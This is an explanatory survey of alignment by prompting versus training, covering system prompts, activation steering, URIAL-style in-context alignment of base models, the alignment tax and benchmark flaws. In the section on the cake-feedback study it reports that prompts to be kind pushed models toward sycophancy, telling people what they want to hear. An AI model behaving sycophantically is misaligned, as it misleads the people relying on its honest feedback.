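# Alignment by prompting: its effect on model capabilities and its limits with objectives that are hard to put into words

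## What do alignment by prompting and alignment without prompts mean?

Alignment by prompting shapes a language model's behaviour using only text in its context, which is the text the model processes before it replies. The added text may be a list of instructions, a description of a persona, or worked examples. Alignment without prompts changes behaviour without adding text to the context. Developers instead train the model's weights further, alter its internal activations while it runs, or alter how it selects its output. The choice among these methods depends largely on how much of the model's general ability each one preserves and how closely the resulting behaviour matches what the developer intended.

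### From base model to assistant

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and a modern model has billions of them. Developers first set the weights by pre-training, in which the network learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge body of text (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may just as well add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

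Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, on examples of requests paired with good replies, followed by reinforcement learning, often from human feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the procedure. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two candidate replies at each turn. A second model, the preference model, learned to predict their choices, and its scores then served as the reward in further training of the assistant. The researchers mostly left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined and let the crowdworkers interpret the words. So preference training, unlike a written instruction, can target an objective that nobody has written down.

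Most assistants in use also run with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. According to *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026), these prompts set the persona, safety limits, output format or subject area. They are meant to outrank the user's requests. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids content about real public figures and a user who wants a homework essay about Taylor Swift. If the system prompt has priority, the model should refuse. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes a longer chain of command, in which the model developer's rules come first, then the deploying organisation's, then the user's.

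Prompts can also align base models. In-context alignment means giving a base model example conversations so that it continues in the same manner and acts as an assistant. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) did this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their prompt contained fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning. The prompt supplies the assistant's entire character in a base model, whereas a system prompt on a post-trained model adjusts a character that training has already formed, so results from one setting may not carry over to the other.

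### Four places to change behaviour

If a friend bakes a bad cake and asks how it tasted, a good reply is candid but kind. A developer who wants a model to reply this way can change its context, activations, decoding or weights.

In the context, the developer writes an instruction: be honest about faults, but be kind. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tested prompts of this sort on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each test item described someone who had made a cake, a poem or a presentation, and gave the speaker's true opinion in stars, from one to five. The model then picked one of eight things to say, such as that the cake was "not amazing". To these choices the researchers fitted a model of polite speech from cognitive science, in which a speaker weighs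 three utilities:

U_total = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

The terms stand for informing the listener, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. Another number, φ, describes that projected balance, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information).

The system prompts moved the models in the expected direction in all three families, but more sharply than the same goals move people. Human speakers went from a φ of 0.49 when their goal was to inform to only 0.37 when it was to be kind. A prompt to make someone feel good, rather than give informative feedback, pushed the models to a pattern that the researchers associate with sycophancy (telling people what they would like to hear), in which the models appear kind but give little weight to either the truth or the listener's actual feelings. This suggests that prompts have a strong but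 rather imprecise effect, though choosing among eight phrases is quite different from free conversation.

Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes a token. In activation steering, the developer multiplies a chosen vector by a number called the steering strength and adds the result to the activations while the model generates text. For more candour about cakes, one might add a vector that represents a sceptical persona. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested similar vectors, for critical roles such as "skeptic" and "judge". These vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector did in a Gemma model, and 98% as much in a Qwen model. Steering introduced no errors on sixteen target facts, but that is a very small check, and the study did not test the effect on general capability. Studies of steering often also score coherence, meaning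 how fluent and internally consistent the output is, usually with another model as the scorer.

Decoding-time alignment changes only decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into text. The developer could have the model write ten replies about the cake, score each with a reward model (a model trained to rate replies) and keep the best. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes finer-grained versions, in which a reward adjusts the odds of each token as the model writes the reply. It also lists hybrids of prompting and decoding-time alignment. One method computes the token scores with and without a safety prompt and amplifies the difference.

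The last place is the weights, some or all of which fine-tuning changes through further training on chosen data. Here the data might be pairs of replies in which the candid and kind one is marked as better. Murthy and colleagues also fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using preference training. Both models prioritized information more after training on a feedback dataset built around instruction following and honesty than after training on one that stresses harmlessness. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The two models did not converge, and the choice of starting model appeared to matter more than the choice of dataset or training method, which suggests that training, too, acts on a character that is partly there already.

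*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's possible behaviour to a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path across it. A developer can quickly remove a prompt or a steering vector, but fine-tuning is hard to undo.

### Latent and expressed capability

People often say in favour of prompts that they cannot damage a model. This is true of the model's latent capability, meaning whatever its weights can produce given some suitable input. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so latent capability stays the same, and deleting the prompt restores the original model.

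Users, however, see expressed capability, which is what the model does in the set-up they are using. Let x be the user's input and y the reply. Without a prompt, the model draws replies from p(y | x), and with one it draws them from p(y | prompt, x). A correct answer may be less probable under the second distribution than under the first. For example, an instruction that makes a model comment gently on cakes might also make it less direct about an error in a proof.

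Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference between conditioning a model on text and training it on that text. Put the numbers 1 to 63 in the context, and the model gives a very high probability to 64 as the next item. Fine-tune it on the same list instead, and it does not expect 64 at the start of a fresh text, though it catches on once the count is under way. The prompt leaves the model's general expectations about text alone, and fine-tuning alters them. The same researchers also joined the two in a method they call context distillation. It trains the weights θ so that the model without the prompt C matches the original model p₀ with it, by minimising a measure of the distance between the two distributions:

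L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

If the new model matched the prompted one perfectly, it would have all the same strengths and weaknesses without a prompt. The capability a model expresses therefore depends on its output distribution, and working without a prompt does not by itself preserve that capability.

System prompts can change much of a model's internal computation, which suggests that they affect more than surface style. Usama and Chang compared the activations of 17 instruction-tuned models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with and without various system prompts. In 14 of the models, the changes reached well beyond the first and last few layers. Among models of up to 14 billion parameters, persona prompts measurably altered about half of all layers on average, and formatting prompts about 44%. These changes don't show that the models lost any ability, but they leave that possibility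 open.

### The alignment tax and the tests that measure it

The alignment tax is the loss of general capability that comes with making a model behave as wanted. Askell and colleagues measured it in 2021 by running the same tests with and without their prompt. On coding problems, the prompt made the smaller models do worse, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did somewhat better with it.

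Some writers use the term more narrowly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reserves it for cases where knowledge remains in the weights but has become harder to elicit, and uses "catastrophic forgetting" for cases where training has overwritten the knowledge. Training can cause either, but a prompt can only make knowledge harder to elicit. The wider definition is more practical because a lower test score does not show which has happened.

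MMLU is one of two tests that come up constantly in this literature. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced it, with 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, at levels from elementary to professional. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes that many of the questions come from practice material for exams. MMLU is a fair measure of whether a model can still use its knowledge from pre-training, but it doesn't require the model to write at length, and it can miss a large loss in other abilities. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), a stronger alignment setting lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score from 71.4 to 69.3, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.2 to 65.5. MMLU alone would have shown a loss of only about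 two points. Under the same treatment, Llama-3.1-8B lost about two points on GSM8K and nothing on MMLU, so the size of the loss depends on the model as well as on the test.

Any single score also combines gains and losses. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 4 31B on 121,305 grammar items in many languages. Only the base model was right on 14.5% of the items, and only the post-trained model was right on 2.9%, for a net loss of 11.6 points. The average hides differences between languages, as the share of items lost ranged from 8.0% in the languages with the most resources to 25.4% in those with few or none.

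The tests themselves have flaws. Some answer keys are wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes how fourteen experts re-annotated part of MMLU by hand to correct such errors, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces how they pass unnoticed from older benchmarks into newer ones. Some tests are also saturated, meaning that the best models score so close together near the ceiling that the test no longer separates them, which makes a modest alignment tax hard to detect. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks.

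MT-Bench measures something closer to what users see. It has 80 multi-turn questions, and a strong model such as GPT-4 judges the replies. The judge's verdicts match human ones more than 80% of the time, according to *InspectorRAGet* (2024). But *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the test, found that judges tend to favour whichever reply comes first, favour long replies over better short ones, and make mistakes in grading mathematics. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that they also favour a confident tone, even where the content is wrong. A fixed correction for length would not work for every judge, because in *Judging the Judges* (2026) Gemini and Llama judges preferred longer replies, a Claude judge preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

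This matters for prompts because tone and length are the easiest things for a prompt to change. A system prompt could raise an MT-Bench score without any gain in ability. Scores on the two tests can also move in opposite directions, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists a lower MMLU score alongside a higher MT-Bench score among the usual symptoms of the alignment tax. Neither test is designed to measure the loss of variety in a model's outputs or the loss of calibration (the match between its confidence and its accuracy), which *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) counts among the costs of alignment training.

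### Why a prompt may fail to control behaviour

If the model's replies about cakes are still not right after the developer has written the instruction about honesty and kindness, the problem could have three distinct explanations.

A prompt may leave part of the objective unstated. The instruction doesn't specify whether the model should volunteer a criticism that nobody requested, or what it should do when the guests arrive in ten minutes. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this underspecification, where a prompt omits essential requirements, so that several inconsistent behaviours all count as valid. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including travel advice, and tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B on prompts that left some of them out. The models met an unstated requirement almost perfectly in 41.1% of cases. The figure was 70.7%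 for format requirements, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under particular conditions, such as a warning about the weather. A change of model version was almost twice as likely to cause a large drop on an unstated requirement as on a stated one.

An objective can also be tacit, meaning that people recognise when it is met but cannot fully describe it. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) contrasts "I'm somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal" with a reply that praises the other person's creativity and wonders how to build on it. Both are polite and both signal a problem, but the first can come across as cold. People can describe part of the difference, such as the second reply having fewer distancing hedges, so tacitness is a matter of degree. Researchers estimate the part that no description captures as an articulability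 gap, which is how much better a model trained directly on human choices predicts them than one limited to stated criteria and programmed checks. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) treats a formal version of the problem, in which no admissible prompt can induce a task, however well the prompt's writer understands it.

The remaining possibility is that the developer stated the requirement and the model did not follow it. When Yang and colleagues stated one requirement at a time, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With nineteen in the same prompt, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama-3.3-70B's to 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but compliance with others fell sharply with no obvious conflict.

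A harsh reply about the cake looks the same whichever explanation is correct, but the remedies conflict. The natural remedy for an unstated objective is to add a sentence to the prompt, and each added sentence makes the model more likely to neglect one of the others. A developer can test for this by cutting the prompt back to a single instruction. If the fault disappears, the cause was probably crowding or conflict between instructions. If it persists however the developer words the instruction, while people still agree on which replies are right, there is a serious possibility that the objective is tacit or that the model lacks the skill.

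## Can a prompt alone turn a base model into an assistant?

Base models are the clearest test of alignment by prompting because earlier training as an assistant cannot explain the result. Experiments since 2023 show that a prompt of about a thousand tokens can make a base model answer a single question much as a trained assistant would. Such prompts work less well for follow-up questions, exact instructions and mathematics.

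### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The main reason to expect a prompt to be enough is the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 with LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model that did surprisingly well against ChatGPT after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version in which a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and alignment then teaches it which formats to use with people. On this view, a base model can already write the assistant's reply, and post-training makes that reply more likely than the many other continuations the model could write.

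If the hypothesis is right, a tuned model and its base should differ mainly in style, and a short prompt that demonstrates the style should recover most of what tuning adds. But no prompt should give the base model an ability it didn't learn in pre-training.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined where a base model and its tuned version predict different tokens. They had the tuned model answer questions, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the reply so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, across 1,000 questions, the base model ranked 77.7% of these tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The differences were mostly in words that open a reply, organise it or introduce a refusal, such as "Here", "However" and "cannot",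 and they became rarer as the reply went on. In a reply about dogs, both models predicted the same tokens for the breed's name and weight.

These percentages make the base model look somewhat better than it is. At every position, it continues text written by the tuned model, so its own mistakes never build up. The percentages also give every token equal weight.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, separated style from substance in a different way. They trained only the last layer of Llama-2 base models to imitate the chat versions. This layer converts the model's internal state into token probabilities, so changing it can restyle the output but doesn't change the earlier processing. Training this layer removed unsafe and toxic replies as completely as full tuning did. It recovered an average of 78% of full tuning's gain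 in truthfulness, but only 58% of its gain on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. In one problem about the price of pastries, the restyled model set out the sum step by step, like the chat model, but gave the total as $894 instead of $694. Because only one digit was wrong, the error would barely affect a count of tokens.

### How URIAL works

Lin and colleagues then built a prompt to supply the style, a method they called URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"). The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and reads like a document that a base model could plausibly continue.

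The prompt opens with a preamble, much like a system prompt. The preamble introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant and identifies the heading that marks each speaker's text. It also states that the assistant's answers should be helpful, honest, well structured and engaging, and that the assistant may decline controversial requests.

Three invented exchanges follow. In the first, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. The assistant sympathises, declines, and suggests talking to someone trusted or going to the authorities. In the second, the user asks how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and in the third, the user asks for common types of renewable energy. The researchers wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, numbered points where they fit, and a closing remark.

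Finally, the user's real question goes under the next question heading, with an empty answer heading below it. The most natural continuation is then an answer in the same manner. The headings also help the model stop, since another question heading would mark the end of the answer. Because the prompt never changes, a server can process it once and reuse the result.

The researchers had GPT models score the replies to a new set of 1,000 instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of its chat version. Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b scored higher with URIAL than their tuned versions did (4.63 against 4.44, and 4.74 against 4.67).

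This result may overstate how well a page and a half of text can replace post-training. The judges scored clarity, depth and engagement as well as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, and the researchers had written the example answers to be clear, detailed and engaging. On the same test, the open models with URIAL were weak at coding and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues expected that tuning might still be necessary there. Chen and colleagues later found that with Llama-2-13B, URIAL cut the rate of unsafe replies to harmful questions from 80% to 5%, nearly as low as in the chat model. But it raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K only from 6.6% to 17.7%, compared with 32.4% for the chat model, and it hardly improved the 7B model's mathematics.

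### Retrieved or fixed examples

A few months before URIAL, *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) chose new examples for every question. A retrieval program searched 9,716 prompts, each paired with a reply from GPT-3.5, and put an average of 9.4 of the most similar pairs before the user's question. GPT-4 compared the replies of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The base model won 11.4% of the comparisons without examples and 78.4% with them, while the chat version of the same model won 84.1%.

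Examples picked at random raised the win rate to 62.9%, so about three quarters of the gain came from showing the model any good exchanges and the rest from choosing relevant ones.

Lin and colleagues also tested retrieved examples on Llama-2-7b and found that they worked worse than URIAL's fixed ones, with average scores of 3.72 and 4.33 respectively. More than half of this difference came from the safety score. One of URIAL's three examples is a refusal, but a retrieval program may not find one. Han ran into the same problem when asking the model for a brutal, swearing "roast" of the user, which it sometimes politely declined to write and sometimes wrote. Of the five closest examples, two were refusals and three were ordinary replies, and Han suspected that this mixture caused the inconsistency.

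### The comparison across base models

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations, and on more base models. OpenAI gave them research access to one of these, GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 before post-training. The table shows scores for six of their nine pairs, on a ten-point scale.

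| Base model | With URIAL, turn 1 | With URIAL, turn 2 | Tuned version, turn 1 | Tuned version, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 7.14 | 8.78 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

The tuned versions did better on the first turn in seven of the nine pairs, and on the second turn in all nine. The two exceptions, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, were both models on which Lin and colleagues had reported success. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the prompted score rose only from 7.61 to 7.71, while the tuned score rose from 7.37 to 8.96. This suggests that URIAL matched post-training in 2023 partly because the post-training of open models was still rather weak.

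Zhao and colleagues also found that some of the improvement credited to the prompt came from the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues had set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks among probable tokens, to zero and added a penalty for repetition. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. At higher temperatures, the base model without examples did much worse, while the tuned version remained steady. So tuning works partly by making improbable, bad continuations rarer, and a developer who uses a base model can get some of the same benefit by not sampling them.

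### Which parts of the prompt matter

The examples contribute more than the rest of the prompt. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) removed the URIAL prompt's headings, preamble and examples in every combination, using Llama-2 base models of three sizes. The 7B model given only the examples averaged 4.28 out of 5, while the 70B model given the headings and preamble but no examples averaged 3.81. The 70B model wrote almost nothing when given only the preamble.

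Once the examples were in place, the preamble mattered mainly for safety. Adding it to the examples raised the 7B model's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00 and lowered its helpfulness score slightly, from 4.36 to 4.25. Zhao and colleagues found that the preamble made no clear difference on MT-Bench, which doesn't test safety, so the two results are compatible. A written description of good conduct therefore has little effect on a base model compared with examples of it, at least for models of this generation.

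Zhao and colleagues then tested which parts of the examples mattered. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the three answers without their questions worked about as well as the full exchanges (6.94 against 6.99), as one would expect if the examples mostly convey a style. Questions without answers made the model worse than no examples. Pairing each question with the answer to a different one did even more harm, cutting the score to 5.04. With six examples instead of three, the same shuffling lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13. The models evidently pick up the relation between question and answer as well as the tone, so they will ignore the user's question if the example answers are unrelated to the example questions.

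A model that sounds like an assistant may still fail to follow exact instructions. Huang and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of 541 requests with constraints that a program can check, such as using only lower-case letters. The 7B base model averaged 26.5%, URIAL lowered this to 20.6%, and the chat version reached 41.5%. At 70B, URIAL made practically no difference (31.1% against 30.9%), and the chat version scored 45.5%. The three example answers in URIAL's prompt have much the same shape, and none has to meet a formal constraint, which may be why the prompt didn't help. On a test of tool use, the prompted 70B model beat its chat version, 57.9 to 41.3, though on only 100 samples.

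### Why second turns fail

MT-Bench's second question usually builds on the first reply. In the URIAL prompt, however, a finished answer is always followed by a new, unrelated question, so a model that continues this pattern is unlikely to draw on its previous answer. Zhao and colleagues proposed that the lack of multi-turn examples causes the low scores, and two of their experiments support this.

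Adding more single-turn examples lowered second-turn scores, eventually below those of the base model with no prompt. Extending URIAL's three examples to two turns each raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples under a separate label raised it to 6.71, closing more than half of the original gap to the tuned version's 7.73. Mistral-7B-v0.2 improved less, from 5.55 to 5.68 with the extended examples and to 6.31 with the three added ones, compared with 7.21 for its tuned version.

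Still, the missing examples can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on single-turn exchanges from the data they had used for prompting. The second-turn score rose as they added data, and Mistral-7B-v0.2 almost caught up with its official tuned version. Single-turn examples therefore carried over to conversations only when the models were trained on them. A developer who relies on examples in the prompt will probably have to demonstrate each kind of situation that matters, which is hard for an assistant that has to handle any kind of request.

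Huang and colleagues saw a similar drop. In their test, Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 6.34 on the first turn and 4.34 on the second. Both scores are far below those Zhao and colleagues reported for the same model and prompt, which is a reason not to compare absolute scores across studies.

### What more examples add

A longer prompt helps up to a point. Lin and colleagues found that using eight examples instead of three made Llama-2-7b much safer (its safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97) but slightly worse in every other respect. Zhao and colleagues got steadier gains with examples from SkillMix, a high-quality dataset, but the first-turn score levelled off between 10 and 30 examples. Beyond 100, Llama-3.1-8B became slightly worse.

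Choosing examples well improved results more than simply adding more of them. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example for URIAL and kept the one that gave the best MT-Bench score. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61. A fifth and sixth example chosen the same way raised it to 7.81, still below the tuned version's 8.27. Because they chose the examples by MT-Bench score, some of this gain is probably specific to that benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the chosen fourth example improved Llama-3.1-8B's results but worsened Mistral-7B-v0.2's.

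With very little data, prompting can match or beat fine-tuning. On first turns, fine-tuning Mistral-7B-v0.2 on up to 50 SkillMix examples worked about as well as putting them in the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the prompt's best score. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning keeps improving as the data grows.

Examples can make a base model more like an assistant if each prompt also contains help with the particular question. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, combined examples with hints about the content of the desired reply. With these prompts, the replies of base Llama 2 and Mistral models were as similar to the tuned versions' replies as the tuned versions' replies were to one another. This is good evidence that the base models could already write such replies, but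 weaker evidence that prompting is a practical method, because someone has to supply the hints.

A reply seems to need its examples mainly at the start. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, compared a base model's token probabilities with and without examples in the prompt. The difference was large at the tokens that separate question from reply and at the beginning of the reply, and it faded after that. Their method, PICA, therefore has two stages:

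1. The model writes the first ten tokens with the examples present, while the program saves its activations at the separator tokens.
2. The program deletes the examples, puts the saved activations back in place, and lets the model finish.

With PICA, Llama-2-7b won 45.9% of comparisons against GPT-3, up from 42.5% with the examples present throughout, and ran 5.45 times as fast. PICA's second stage acts on activations, so the method combines prompting with steering rather than using a prompt alone. It often did badly on requests for lists, where the model seemed to need the examples again at the start of each new item. Safety also remained poor, at 2.09 out of 5 for Llama-2-7b against 5.00 for the chat version. Liu and colleagues tested only models of 7 and 13 billion parameters from the Llama-2 and Mistral families.

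### Newer base models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, and there are reasons to think newer base models respond differently. One is that web pages collected since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 contain many conversations with chatbots, so a base model trained on them may already have learned to imitate an assistant. A prompt that elicits this behavior relies partly on other models' post-training, which would make prompting look more effective than it would with a base model trained on older text. The size of this effect is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues measured a score of 6.25 for Llama-3.1-8B on first turns with no prompt, while Huang and colleagues measured 2.75 for the older Llama-2-7B, but decoding settings and the quality of pre-training may account for much of the difference.

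The most recent test, by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, used base versions of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion), mostly checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pre-training. The developers of both models have published their training data, so anyone could count the assistant dialogues in it.

The study also replaces the vague parts of the hypothesis with a quantity. Critics had objected that a few examples often fail to bring a model to its best performance, and the original wording didn't specify whether they should. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task T at a target score δ, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that uses the model and reaches the score:

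C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Such a program can include a prompt, a set of fine-tuning examples or added weights, so prompting and training can be compared on one scale, in bits. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that are very complex without the model can be done by short programs that use it. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the experiments give only upper bounds on it.

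The researchers tested GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval. Prompts, including a version of URIAL with two examples, did best among the shortest programs, but their gains were generally modest. Fine-tuning on a subset of the data produced larger gains with longer programs. Some very short programs were still highly effective. The base models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. This is much better than the mathematics result Chen and colleagues obtained from Llama-2, and it suggests that the newer model already had the ability and needed only a short program to elicit it.

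Exact instructions were again harder for the base models, which needed programs of more than 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores on IFEval, hundreds of times the size of URIAL's prompt. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved the scores of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B on either GSM8K or IFEval. A short prompt could now achieve what had previously taken a training set. Some of this may be due to familiarity, since the post-training of both models included the training data for these tests. None of the three tasks is a conversation, so it is still unclear whether URIAL would hold up better over two turns on these models than it did on GPT-4-Base.

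## Does a prompted base model keep abilities that alignment training weakens?

Post-training makes most models' replies less varied and often makes their confidence less reliable, and safety training can lower their reasoning scores. A base model with an aligning prompt seems to keep some of the variety, but the prompt also makes its replies less varied. Only one study appears to have measured this loss of variety directly, using a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and none seems to have measured how the prompt affects the reliability of the model's confidence. Most other evidence comes from open models of up to 72 billion parameters and compares tuned models with base models that had no aligning prompt.

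### Early measurements of the tax

Askell and colleagues tested their prompt on base models of seven sizes, the smallest with 13 million parameters. On the coding problems, the prompt lowered only the smaller models' scores, but it slightly reduced accuracy at every size on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. This loss would hardly matter in practice, since changing the test's format had a much larger effect, but it shows that a prompt can lower even a large model's score.

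The only trained alternative in these tests was context distillation, which imitates the prompt's effect and also slightly reduced accuracy on Lambada. The results therefore show that an aligning prompt does little harm to a large base model's abilities, but not that it does less harm than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Losses from RLHF itself appeared soon afterwards in InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) recounts that OpenAI reduced them by mixing pretraining gradients into RLHF, so that the model kept training on ordinary text while it learned from feedback. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later, broader study in which RLHF lowered performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Model merging was the best remedy in that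 study, though a slight loss remained. It combines the weights of different models, for instance by averaging those from before and after RLHF.

Some stages of post-training weaken a model's abilities more than others. In *CapTrack* (2026), which covers legal and medical domains, instruction tuning caused the most forgetting. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model, caused much less and sometimes reversed part of it. Robustness and default behaviour degraded more than knowledge did.

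### Reasoning after safety training

Recent work on the tax focuses on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training.

*Safety Tax* (2025) studied models trained in two stages. Reasoning training improved their reasoning but made them less safe, and safety training then restored their safety but weakened their reasoning. The study used two safety datasets, and according to the *Comprehensive Survey*, better safety came with a larger loss of general ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off.

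This tax is a weak argument for prompting a base model, because the alignment training started from a model that had already had reasoning training. A base model would lack whatever the reasoning training added.

### How much variety post-training removes

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten replies to each of a set of open-ended requests and grouped those with equivalent meanings. The base model Llama-3-8B's replies fell into 8.13 groups on average, compared with 2.58 for its tuned version. But a reward model scored the tuned version's replies 7.62 on average and the base model's 1.28, so much of the base model's variety probably came from poor replies.

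The narrowing is visible at the level of single tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured it with a branching factor B, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. They took the entropy H of the output (a measure of its unpredictability), averaged it over the N tokens and exponentiated the result:

B = exp( H(Y₁…Y_N | x) / N )

Post-training typically reduced B by a factor of two to five. At the start of a reply, B could fall by as much as a factor of ten, from 12 to 1.2, which leaves almost no variation in how the reply begins.

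Some tasks test a model's ability to be unpredictable. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama-3.1 base models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with four tuned versions of each. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7. The base models also produced 7 most often, but their distributions were roughly ten times closer to uniform.

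The same models then played rock paper scissors against a program that could read their probabilities for the next move and counter the most likely one. At 70B, the base model's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 15.0 percentage points, while the gap for the tuned versions was 21.3 to 50.1 points. In a hide-and-seek game against a similar opponent, the 70B base model finished 51.0 points ahead, while the tuned versions ranged from 6.2 points ahead to 38.0 points behind.

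West and Potts also held four contests between four-line poems by the 70B base model and two of its tuned versions. Human judges ranked a poem by the base model as the most original every time, but never as the most pleasant, and they liked one best overall only once. Four contests are too few to show much about creativity, but the results suggest how training on human preferences could reduce originality. The judges tended to prefer the poems they found pleasant, and their preferences had almost no relation to originality.

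Larger models lose more variety in post-training. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character and other features. The labels were more varied for larger base models but less varied for larger tuned ones. Springer and colleagues attribute this to post-training data covering a narrow range of content, which larger models fit more closely. Adding more post-training examples reduced variety further, as this explanation predicts.

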